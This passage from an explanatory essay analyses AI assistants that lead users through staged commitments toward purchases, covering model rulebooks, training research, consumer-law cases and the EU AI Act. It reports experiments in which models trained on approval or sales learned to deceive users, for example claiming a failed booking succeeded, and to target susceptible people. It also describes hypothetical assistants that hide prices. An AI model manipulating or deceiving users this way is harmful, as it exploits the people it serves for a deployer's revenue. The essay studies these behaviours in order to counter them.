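A register of commercial goals would help auditors catch the tactic once a product is on sale, but the companies that train the models can act earlier. Some publish documents describing how their models should behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec, which was reorganised in October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both companies rule out manipulation in general terms. It is less clear whether their clauses cover a sequence in which every reply is harmless on its own.

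### How far the published rulebooks reach

OpenAI's new Model Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The recipe company's assistant weakened that ability when it kept the yearly plan from the man for more than two weeks.

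*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's criticism of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI says the model should also consider how the user might respond if they noticed consequences they had overlooked or had longer to think, which is close to the endorsement test. It adds that a model must not treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant therefore couldn't justify hiding a price by saying the man would be glad of the plan.

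Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. (By "developer" OpenAI means a business that builds on its models, such as the recipe company.) The earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), barred models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model providers. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the correct reply is that the free plan may be enough. But in another example, a shop instructs its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and OpenAI marks a reply that does so as correct. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so developers can probably still give such instructions.

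OpenAI justified the latitude by arguing that businesses that restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That argument is weak here because customers won't switch to a competitor over a tactic they don't notice.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution gives users firmer protection. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational judgement, and a deployer cannot instruct it to manipulate users against their interests. The constitution also includes a check that suits a sequence of commitments well. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. On day 2, Claude would need to ask whether it could comfortably tell the man that his answers about family illness would later help to sell him a $119 plan. The recipe company could still argue that a healthier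 diet is not against his interests.

| Provision | Does it reach the meal-plan sequence? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: no pursuit of revenue for model providers (2025) | No, because the sales goal belongs to the recipe company |
| OpenAI: no use of its models for manipulation (2025, unchanged in 2026) | Only if someone first classes the sequence as manipulation |
| OpenAI: limits on cost agreed before the assistant acts alone (2025) | No, because the man makes the payment himself |
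| OpenAI: support for human agency (2026) | Yes in substance, but as a default |
| OpenAI: careful use of memories and earlier chats (2026) | Partly, since it concerns what the user wants and not how to win his agreement |
| Anthropic: no manipulation against users' interests | Probably, if the model recognises the pattern |
| Anthropic: engaging only as a trusted friend would be | Barely, because the man is not using the app compulsively |

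The provision on memories is new. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) calls it the most interesting part of the update for businesses that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without letting that override the details of a request, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. The first requirement would have helped the people in Yang's experiments whose assistants held their earlier statements against them. Adapting silently or naturally makes conversation smoother, but it also makes it harder for a user to see that an old answer has shaped a new offer.

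All of these provisions depend on the model having access to the sequence. Most examples in the Model Spec pair a short prompt with a good and a bad reply, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they are not meant to simulate a full conversation. The Spec also describes only the model, not the rest of the product, which includes memory and other features. Suppose the recipe company's software gives the assistant its sales instruction only on day 18. When the model asked about blood pressure on day 2, it would have had no sales aim to disclose and would have broken no rule. The company would have built the sequence from steps that were innocent on their own, so a rule about sequences has to bind the deployer as well as the model.

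### How training can produce the tactic

A developer can also accidentally train an assistant to use the tactic, as in the earlier case of a recipe assistant rewarded only for sales. Reinforcement learning scores a model's replies or conversations and makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Rewarding approval or session length carries the same risk as rewarding sales.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style chats and travel booking. The models learned to win approval through manipulation or deception, for example by telling a user that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Mixing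 in safety training or filtering the training data with a model judge helped in some cases, but in others made the manipulation subtler.

That experiment used simulated people, but a milder version of the problem reached real ones in April 2025, when an update unintentionally made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI explained that it teaches models partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said it would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account, it said that an added reward based on those ratings had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared this second account to a good engineering post-mortem.

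Training models to increase sales can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. This experiment and the one by Williams and colleagues show that training on an audience's response can teach models dishonest ways to get it. Neither measured sequences of growing requests, so it is an inference that such training could also teach incremental commitment tactics.

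A worked example shows why the choice of reward matters. In the invented sleep-company results from earlier, the staged sequence led to 18 purchases per 100 people, 9 of them regretted, and the upfront offer led to 9, of which 1.8 were regretted. Training that rewards sales prefers the staged sequence by 18 to 9. Training that rewards only the purchases people keep still prefers it, by 9.0 to 7.2. The developer could also subtract a penalty for each regretted purchase:

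reward = purchases kept − λ × purchases regretted

Here λ is the size of the penalty, measured in kept purchases. The staged sequence scores 9.0 − 9.0λ and the upfront offer scores 7.2 − 1.8λ, so the upfront offer scores higher when λ is above 0.25. A small penalty is enough because the calculation includes everyone who would regret the purchase after a full explanation.

A company normally sees only the refunds that people claim without prompting. If a third of the regretful buyers claim one, the staged group appears to keep 15 purchases and return 3, while the upfront group keeps 8.4 and returns 0.6. λ then has to exceed 2.75, eleven times the earlier threshold, before training favors the upfront offer. A developer who wants to train on regret therefore has to measure it by explaining the sequence to a sample of buyers.

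OpenAI stated in its March 2026 account that it intends to optimise replies for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide which time is beneficial, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to define it broadly. Platformer listed falling engagement among the business risks OpenAI was focusing on by the end of 2025. The commitment also covers only OpenAI's own training, so it would not apply to a deployer that adjusts a model to sell more meal plans.

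### ChatGPT's teaser endings

ChatGPT often ends an answer by offering to do more, as in the potato conversation that Hiniker and colleagues describe. Some endings also hint at something the answer left out, as in this invented example: "There is one mistake that ruins most roast potatoes. Want to know what it is?"

Critics group both with the tricks of social media. Michal Luria, who helped research the Center for Democracy & Technology's list of 37 chatbot patterns, said in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, "Instead of infinite scroll, we get a follow-up action after each prompt." The list therefore classifies such endings as infinite scroll, not "teasers".

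OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, and it introduced pop-ups suggesting a break. Luria and her colleagues objected that the pop-up offered only "keep chatting" and "this was helpful", with no way to say that it had not helped. In the October 2026 update, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules and let style adapt to what people prefer. But people's preferences are a poor guide to how an assistant should end a conversation, because the curiosity hook in the companion-app experiments kept people talking without putting them off.

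Many closing offers are useful. A person who has just learned that she can claim a tax deduction may not know that the assistant can also draft the form unless it offers, and a good tutor proposes the next exercise. The roast-potato ending is objectionable because the mistake belonged in the answer. Developers can test other closing offers by checking whether the user had already asked for what is being offered. If she had, the assistant should have included it in the answer. If it is a separate task, the assistant should name it plainly so that she can judge whether she wants it.

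The developer can also remove closing offers from a random half of conversations and compare the two halves. If people who see the offers send more messages but do not finish more of what they came to do, the offers are mainly prolonging the chat.

A teaser trains the assistant to collect small agreements even though it has no target request behind it, and a deployer can end a series of those agreements with a pitch for its product.

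### A rule for the meal-plan assistant

The recipe company could write the following into its assistant's instructions. A model developer could train the same behaviour without the product details.

A developer whose assistant offers a free plan and later a yearly plan can give it four rules. When the assistant first offers the free plan, it must say that it will later offer a yearly plan, when it will do so, and that the yearly plan costs $119 in total. It must ask again whenever users would give more money or personal information, or commit for longer, than they have agreed to, and it must say what is new and what it is for. It must never present an earlier agreement, answer or effort as a reason to accept, but it may report results that help the user judge the plan, including unfavourable ones. It must let the user stop in one step, at any time and without giving a reason, and it must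 not answer a refusal with another offer.

**State the end and the full cost first.** A company could try to evade this clause by having the assistant quote "less than $10 a month" for a plan that charges $119 at once, or list a dozen products so that the likely one is hard to notice. The rule therefore specifies the total and names one product. The company could also have the assistant mention the plan once and hope the man forgets it, so the assistant should repeat the price when he enters his card number on day 5.

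The clause would do harm if it applied too early, so the duty starts with the first offer that leads towards a yearly plan. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't need to hear about the plan. An assistant that can't foresee where a task will end, like the coding agent discussed earlier, should list the requests it expects to make.

**Assistants should ask again when the commitment grows.** A company could evade this clause by dividing one large increase into many small ones, each too trivial to mention. The clause should therefore require comparing each request with what the user originally agreed to, not with the previous step. But OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that repeatedly confirming trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically, and recommended agreeing limits in advance instead. In its example, an assistant booking a business trip first confirms the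 dates, the hotel area and a total budget of $4,000, then books everything without asking about each taxi. In the meal-plan case, the assistant should ask for fresh consent at three points: the health details, the card number and the payment for the year.

Requiring the assistant to add "but you are free to refuse" to each request may make users more likely to comply. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 74 effect sizes from 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.51). That is as large as the average foot-in-the-door effect for charitable requests. The effect was stronger face to face than in other settings.

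The evidence behind that average is poor. Fillon and colleagues rated only seven studies as having a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40. An effect of 0.11 would raise a 30% acceptance rate only to about 34%, and the true effect could be zero. They estimated that experiments of this kind had on average about a 6% chance of producing a statistically significant result, close to the 5% expected from chance alone, so many failed attempts have probably gone unpublished.

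The weak evidence and the strong evidence support the same practice. A reminder that the user is free to refuse is true, and she may be glad of it, but a company cannot offer it as proof that she chose freely, because it may be a selling technique or have no effect. The assistant should give her a real way to refuse, such as a "no thanks" button as prominent as the one for accepting, and the company should test the reminder's wording like any other part of the sales message.

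**The assistant must not cite an earlier yes as a reason to agree again.** If the rule banned only quoting the user's earlier answers, an assistant could get round it by saying that "people who take their family's health seriously" usually continue. This clause covers that sentence too, because the sentence uses the man's own answer as a reason to pay. Only the first clause helps when the assistant never mentions the earlier agreements, which can still influence the user, as they did with the yard signs.

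An overly strict reading of the clause would deprive people of useful facts. If the man who cooked eleven recipes had one for each of eighteen evenings, he also skipped seven, and an assistant that reports both numbers helps him decide. The clause also needs an exception for reminders a user has asked for, as the runner did, provided they stay within the limits the user set.

**Stopping should be as easy as continuing.** An assistant could evade this rule by accepting a refusal and then asking one more question or offering a monthly plan instead. It could also let users leave in one step but delete what they have saved, such as recipes. An auditor can count the steps needed to continue and to stop, and list what the user loses by leaving. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology made related recommendations to chatbot companies, including reversible choices, a display of the time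 and money a user has spent, and no guilt-inducing language by default when someone tries to leave.

The clause forbids an assistant from making users argue for something they have already requested. The assistant should still be able to ask one question when a request is unclear or the result would be permanent, such as "Do you want to cancel the plan or delete your account?" It should also be able to express a doubt while doing what the user asked. Both protect the user.

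### Whether such training carries over

A prompt instruction affects only the product that uses it. A model developer would want the behaviour to hold in products nobody has built yet, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

*Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) reports encouraging results from experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

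Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of the same company was more pessimistic in the *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalised better than drilling on examples in their tests, while Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. OpenAI also lists poor generalisation among the reasons its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, since a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

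For incremental commitment, this is a reason not to train a model on a thousand meal-plan transcripts and test it only on a hundred more. The model might learn to announce the price of recipes and still lead a user of a budgeting app, one harmless question at a time, towards sharing two years of bank transactions. In a better experiment, the developer would train one copy of the model on examples of the rule, a second on the reasons for it and a third on both, and leave a fourth unchanged. The developer would then use the staged simulations described earlier to test all four on kinds of product absent from the training. If the tactic fell from 30% of conversations to 3% with recipes but only to 24% with bank data, 24% would be the better estimate for a new product.

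These findings also bear on how much to leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic generally prefers broad principles because fixed rules can work badly in situations their writers did not foresee, but its constitution says clear rules make sense where individual judgement "may be insufficiently robust". Stating the price early is a good candidate for a fixed rule, since a model with a sales goal can always generate a plausible reason to wait, and an auditor can check the date the price was stated. Deciding whether eleven dinners count as evidence or as pressure requires judgement. The recipe company could easily delete either instruction, so the price rule will bind deployers only if the model's developer makes it one of the few rules they cannot override.

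## What regulators' dark-pattern cases already forbid

Companies that deploy AI assistants must obey consumer law, whatever instructions they give the assistant. Sellers hid larger aims to win small agreements long before chatbots existed, and regulators have spent decades working out how to respond. In the United States the main regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC bases its cases on false impressions, hidden terms and charges without consent, not on the way a seller's requests grow.

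### A survey at the door

Encyclopaedia Britannica sold its books mainly in people's homes. One way its salesmen got inside was to pose as market researchers with an "Advertising Research Analysis" questionnaire. The company supplied a letter from its director of advertising to show anyone who doubted the story, and the salesmen threw the answers away. Freedman and Fraser's caller had used much the same opening in Palo Alto, with a survey about soap.

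The FTC found the practice deceptive because Britannica's salesmen hid the purpose of the visit. In 1976 it ordered them to hand over a three-by-five-inch card, in ten-point bold type, before entering. The card had to name the company and the salesperson and state that the purpose of the call was to sell encyclopaedias, and the salesperson had to give the customer time to read it before starting the pitch. Britannica also collected names through contests and offers of free information, and the FTC required a notice beside the signature space warning that a salesperson might contact anyone who replied.

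Britannica accepted the findings but challenged the remedy, saying the card would ruin the conversation. It offered an ordinary business card and a spoken explanation instead. It also argued that the order violated its right to advertise. In *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Fairchild (1979) upheld the order for the majority of a federal appeals court. Fairchild answered that the order only required Britannica to tell people truthfully what it was doing, not to argue against its own product.

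Judge Harlington Wood, dissenting, thought the card would make the company look as if it had "some strange marketplace malady" and send even willing buyers to a competitor. Early price disclosure has the same drawback. The FTC's lawyers pointed out that many people did not want a visit from an encyclopaedia salesman, and that Britannica got more replies by not mentioning one. That is close to the fourth element of the working definition, lower acceptance upfront.

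The dispute was about how prominent a disclosure has to be. In *Crowell Collier Publishing Co* (1966), the FTC had already ordered another encyclopaedia seller to stop its fake surveys and reveal at first contact that its representatives were salesmen, but a spoken statement was enough. Fairchild thought the FTC might have become stricter because it realised that earlier remedies had not worked. When an assistant mentions its yearly plan halfway through a message about lentils, the disclosure is comparable to the spoken statement, whereas the equivalent of the card would be a separate message before the first question.

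### When the truth comes later

By the time Britannica's customers signed, they knew that they were buying an encyclopedia, not answering a survey, and they knew who was selling it. A seller might think that this cures the earlier deception.

A federal appeals court rejected that defence in *Resort Car Rental System v. FTC* (1975). The company traded as "Dollar-A-Day", a name that was misleading about what its cars cost. The court held that a seller breaks the law by using deception to win the first contact, even if the buyer learns the truth before signing. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) lists the case with nine other court decisions that reached the same conclusion, and calls such openings "misleading door openers". In 1994, Congress wrote a similar rule for telephone sales, which requires callers to disclose promptly that they are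 selling something.

The FTC's 2015 statement applies the principle to advertisements disguised as articles. A label that readers see only after clicking does not correct the false impression that made them click. The deception matters legally if it leads people to engage with an advertisement they would otherwise have ignored, even when every claim about the product is true.

This is the most useful doctrine in American consumer law against incremental-commitment tactics. If the recipe company's opening was deceptive, the company can't defend itself by saying that its day-18 message gave the man the full price and an easy way to refuse.

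It is hard to show that the opening was deceptive. On day 1 the assistant offered a week of free dinners, and it kept that promise. On day 2 it asked about blood pressure and family illness, saying the answers would help it fit the plan to him. That was true, but it didn't mention that the answers would also help to sell him something. The law covers both lies and omissions that would mislead people acting reasonably and affect what they do.

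The company would reply that everybody expects a recipe company to sell recipes, and the FTC accepts that some promotion is obvious from its content. A householder talking to someone posing as a researcher has no such clue that a sales pitch is coming. A case about the health questions is arguable, but a case about the free week looks weak. The FTC would have a much easier case if the assistant had told the man that it had nothing to sell.

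Personalisation could help the FTC, which judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group by how reasonable members of that group would understand it. If the company's assistant singles out people who fear a stroke, the test becomes how a reasonable person with that fear would understand a question about his father.

### Time to change one's mind

A cooling-off rule, by contrast, lets buyers cancel without showing that anybody deceived them. *The FTC's Door-to-Door Sales Rule* (1975) describes the American version, which took effect on 7 June 1974. It gives people who buy at home three business days to cancel for a full refund, and sellers must tell them about this right. The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Carpets "R" Us, Inc., et al* (1976) required a Maryland carpet seller to stop bait-and-switch selling and start telling customers about their right to cancel.

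A rule that lets buyers cancel for a refund suits a sequence of requests in which every statement is true, because it gives buyers time to think after the persuader has gone. It helps buyers who found it awkward to refuse more than those whose view of themselves has changed. Cancelling also means reversing a commitment, which the sequence has made harder. A notice listing the requests in order, alongside the refund offer, would give buyers something new to think about.

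The American rule does not cover purchases made entirely online. European Union law is broader and generally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online contract. In *Sofatutor* (2023), an Austrian consumer association challenged a learning platform for schoolchildren whose 30-day free trial turned into a paid subscription. The EU's Court of Justice held that customers normally get one withdrawal period, at the start of the trial. They get another when the paid period begins if the company failed to state clearly at the start that payment would follow.

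The ruling gives companies a reason to disclose the price early, because a company that hides it has to give customers a second period to reconsider. But that period only helps customers who know about it, and a parent who has forgotten the trial will not use it.

### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

The best-documented online case concerns Prime, Amazon's subscription for fast delivery and video, which cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year when the FTC sued in 2023. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) describes the sign-up process screen by screen. After a shopper chose a product and entered an address and a card, she saw a page offering Prime. A large orange button with words such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled her in a trial, even if she then abandoned the purchase, and the trial became a paid subscription unless she cancelled. To decline, she had to find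 a less prominent link saying that she did not want fast, free shipping.

Members could join Prime with one or two clicks, but cancelling on a computer took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options. On a phone it took eight pages. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", and Gray and colleagues used it to demonstrate temporal analysis. Amazon first invited members to look back at their "journey with Prime" and showed them which services they had used. It then offered other payment plans, then a chance to pause, and finally the button that ended the membership.

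A shopper who thought she was choosing a delivery speed had not agreed to a subscription, so the sign-up page was a trick, not an incremental-commitment tactic. The "journey" page is closer to that tactic because it showed a member her past use when she was trying to cancel, much as the recipe assistant brought up the eleven dinners.

The FTC relied on its general ban on deceptive and unfair practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). ROSCA applies to online sales with a "negative option", in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The seller has three duties:

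- to disclose all material terms clearly before obtaining the customer's billing information;
- to get the customer's express informed consent before charging her;
- to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

The first duty concerns the order of the steps, so it is especially relevant here. Judge John Chun decided that question before trial in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025). Amazon collected card details on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on the next. It argued that it got permission to use the card for Prime only when it showed the terms. Chun held that the Act requires disclosure before the seller obtains the card details, whatever permission it gets later. A company may offer to reuse a stored card, but only after the customer has seen the terms.

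He left the other questions to a jury because both sides had evidence on whether the terms were clear, whether shoppers had consented and whether cancelling was simple. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), the two sides settled before the jury could decide, on the Thursday of the week the trial opened, with no admission of guilt. Amazon told PBS that it and its executives had always followed the law.

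The settlement requires Amazon to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that the unwanted enrolments and delayed cancellations affected 35 million people. Amazon must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the cost and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* records Chun's finding about billing details. Because the case ended in a settlement, no higher court has reviewed that finding, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

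The FTC had also tried to write a broader "click to cancel" rule, which would have made leaving any subscription as easy as joining it. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2025) reported that a federal appeals court struck the rule down that summer. The court objected to a missing economic analysis, not to easy cancellation, so the decision doesn't prevent the FTC from trying again. The decision also left in place ROSCA's own requirement of a simple way to cancel, and Amazon settled a case under it that September.

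European authorities got Amazon to change the same process earlier and without a fine. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon renamed its "Cancel My Benefits" button, which did not cancel anything, to "Continue to Cancel". American members did not get the new label until October 2022, according to the district court. By then Amazon had promised the Commission and national consumer authorities, who were applying the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, that European members could cancel in two clicks.

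### Credit Karma and Fortnite

Credit Karma, a website that shows people their credit scores and recommends financial products, told users that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards. When a user applied, the lender checked her credit record, which could lower her score. The FTC alleged in 2022 that lenders turned down almost a third of the people who applied for these offers. It treated the claims as ordinary deception, and Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million and stop making such claims without evidence.

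Credit Karma's flow resembles an incremental commitment because a promising message led people to disclose information and put in effort. But the FTC based its case on the word "pre-approved". If the company had written "you may qualify" instead, the same steps would probably have been lawful.

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons let players buy items by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an outfit. Epic stored payment cards by default and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The FTC called both the charges and the lockouts unfair, and an unfairness claim does not require a false statement.

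A stored card makes the last step of a staged sale very small. The man with the meal plan entered his card number on day 5 for a free trial. On day 18 he could spend $119 with one tap, without pausing to find his wallet. He knew he was buying something, though, so the Fortnite case would not help him.

### Rules about prices and bait

In drip pricing, the online form of the low-ball, a seller shows a low price first and adds compulsory charges as the customer gets closer to paying. Since April 2025, British law has required traders who advertise a price to include all compulsory charges in it. An American rule in force since May 2025 covers only live-event tickets and short-term accommodation.

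These rules would stop the sleep company from adding a $30 set-up fee after a customer had agreed to pay $240. They do not specify when a seller must bring up the price, so an assistant that says nothing about money for seventeen days and then quotes the correct total has complied.

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists some practices as unlawful in all circumstances. One is bait advertising, in which a trader invites people to buy at a certain price without disclosing that it has reason to doubt it can supply reasonable quantities at that price. Another is bait-and-switch, in which a trader advertises one product and then, for instance, refuses to take orders for it, intending to sell a different one. Incremental commitment is not on the blacklist, but the list is an attractive model because a regulator who proves a listed practice doesn't have to show that it changed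 anyone's decision.

The same directive has a more flexible rule against misleading omissions. A trader breaks it by failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice when that intent isn't apparent from the context and the omission is likely to lead the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" he would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that phrase to include steps before a purchase, such as entering a shop. Giving a card number for a free trial could well count too.

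### How regulators prove their cases

Some of the FTC's best evidence came from Amazon's own experiments. In 2018 an Amazon team tested a clearer sign-up page on a small group of shoppers. The team changed "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the link for declining to "No Thanks", and moved the price out of the small print. The FTC alleged that Amazon tried such improvements four times between 2018 and 2021, and that each time sign-ups fell and managers reversed the changes.

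These tests resemble an upfront comparison, because similar shoppers saw the same offer with its terms stated more clearly to some than to others. But a fall in sign-ups when the terms were clearer does not prove that the original page had tricked everyone who would otherwise have joined. Some may have understood that page and found "free shipping" more tempting than "free trial". The FTC therefore needed other evidence to show what people had understood.

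Some of the evidence came from funnel data, which record how many people reach each step and how many leave. Amazon judged the Iliad process by how many cancellations it prevented. The district court noted evidence that many members who entered the process and failed to cancel used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. People who had changed their minds because they valued Prime would presumably have used it. Amazon answered with studies in which consumers found and completed the process without trouble, and with evidence that other subscription services used similar steps.

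The rest of the evidence came from complaints and surveys. When Amazon asked departing members why they were leaving, one answer was that they had never meant to sign up. In one document, employees called unintended enrolment "an unspoken cancer". Other employees testified that it affected only a small number of customers. According to the FTC, Neil Lindsay, the executive then responsible for Prime, told designers that people who joined unknowingly would see what a good programme it was and stay. If he did, he was arguing that a good outcome excuses the method, a view that most accounts of manipulation reject.

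All of these kinds of proof are harder to get with an assistant. A recipe assistant, for example, may never write the same message twice. Amazon personalised its sign-up page using a shopper's history and basket, but it used a limited set of designs that a judge could examine.

| Evidence in the Amazon case | Difficulty with an assistant | Possible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures of the pages | Each user sees different wording | Timelines of requests from a random sample of users |
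| Tests of clearer pages | The company may never have tried announcing the price early | A randomised upfront comparison, which the regulator orders |
| Counts of people at each step | Conversations have no fixed steps | Counts by type of request, such as health details, card number and payment |
| Cancellation surveys and complaints | Users seldom notice a gradual sequence | Surveys of buyers after they have seen the whole sequence |
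| Staff emails | Training may produce the tactic without anyone discussing it | The assistant's instructions, its training rewards and the sales reports managers received |

Investigators can use a random sample to show what a company generally does without establishing what happened in every conversation. Suppose they draw 400 histories from everyone who started the free meal plan and received a yearly offer, and find that the price first appeared after the health questions in 380 of them. The estimate is 95%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The company could not plausibly blame the timing on a few unusual chats. Determining whether the timing affected sales would still require the upfront comparison.

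Evidence of what managers knew would also have to come from different records. Chun held that, if Amazon had broken the law, Lindsay and another executive, Jamil Ghani, were personally liable because they had authority over the Prime pages and had repeatedly received reports about the problems. Reckless indifference was enough, so the FTC did not have to prove intent to defraud. An executive who trains an assistant on sales and keeps receiving reports that buyers feel misled would be in a similar position. An executive who never asks for such reports would be harder to hold liable, which is a reason to make companies measure refunds and buyers' regret.

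All of this depends on companies keeping the evidence. A deployer can change an instruction in seconds, and the old conversations may then be impossible to reproduce. The deployer would need to keep the timelines, dated copies of its instructions, and a record of which model it used.

### The meal plan under these rules

Applied to the original meal-plan case, the rules catch less than their number suggests.

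| Rule | Does it reach the original case? | A change that would strengthen the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US ban on deceptive first contact | Arguably, because of the health questions | The assistant denies that it has anything to sell |
| ROSCA | No, if the trial lapses and the year ends without renewal | The yearly plan renews automatically |
| US cooling-off rule | No, because the sale is online | A salesperson visits him at home |
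| EU right of withdrawal | Normally yes, for 14 days after he buys | None needed |
| British total-price rule | It applies, and the company complies | A compulsory fee appears after the quoted price |
| EU bans on bait advertising and bait-and-switch | No | The company advertises a $60 plan it does not intend to sell |
| EU rule on misleading omissions | Possibly, if he could not tell that the early steps were part of a sale | The assistant presents itself as an independent health adviser |

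The American analysis would change if the yearly plan renewed automatically until the man cancelled, because ROSCA would then apply. The company took his card on day 5 but did not disclose the plan's terms until day 18, so on Chun's reading it would have obtained his billing information too early. It could comply by showing him the terms on day 18 and then asking whether he wanted to use the stored card or enter another. That would restore a short pause before payment, but he would still have spent seventeen days not knowing about the plan.

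A careful company could remove even the arguable violations. Its assistant could say on day 1 that it sells a yearly plan for $119, explain that answers to health questions will also shape its offers, and never mention a false deadline or discount. On day 18 it could write, "You told me you always finish what you start. Shall we finish this?" That message would use his own words to make refusing uncomfortable, without lying to him or hiding any terms.

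The FTC could still call this unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefit. The company would point out that the man knew the price from the start and could have tapped "no", and the cases here offer little to rebut this. Epic charged players for things they had not chosen to buy, and Amazon made members go through extra pages to cancel. None of these decisions treats a person's wish to be consistent as a similar obstacle to avoiding harm.

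## Writing a legal prohibition for AI assistants

Legislators could close that gap with rules written for AI. The European Union, China and several American states already have rules on manipulation by AI systems or online interfaces, but none of the provisions discussed here explicitly covers a staged sequence of requests. Some apply only when the harm is greater than a $119 purchase is likely to cause, and others apply only to companion chatbots.

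### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. To prove a violation, a regulator has to establish five elements. In the original meal-plan case, a recipe company's assistant led a man from free dinners to a $119 yearly plan, which the assistant first mentioned on day 18.

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Does the meal-plan case meet it? |
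| --- | --- |
| Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes, the recipe company uses it |
| The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques | Arguably, because it hid why it was asking for early agreements |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Arguably, though he knew the full price before he paid |
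| The person therefore takes a decision he would not otherwise have taken | Only an upfront comparison could show this, and only for users as a group |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not |

Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, the word "purposefully" would not excuse a company that trained its assistant on sales, even if no employee had designed the sequence. The guidelines cover techniques that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, and they recognise that a system can learn such techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The Act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the word itself seems to support a narrower reading.

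The harm requirement is much harder to satisfy. The preamble refers to sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A man who pays $119 for a year of recipes he may well use has suffered little harm by any of these measures.

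A regulator could try adding up the losses, since the article also covers harm to a "group of persons". If 100,000 people began the sequence and it raised purchases by 5 percentage points, the 5,000 extra sales would bring in $595,000. But the buyers would have received something for their money, and some would be content with it. Under the preamble, common, legitimate and lawful commercial practices are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. A court would probably want evidence that a substantial number of people had suffered more than a disappointing purchase.

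The budgeting assistant described earlier, which steered users towards sharing two years of bank transactions with lenders, is a better candidate. If lenders used the data to sell expensive loans to people who were short of money, the harm could be large and last for years. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it has the same harm threshold.

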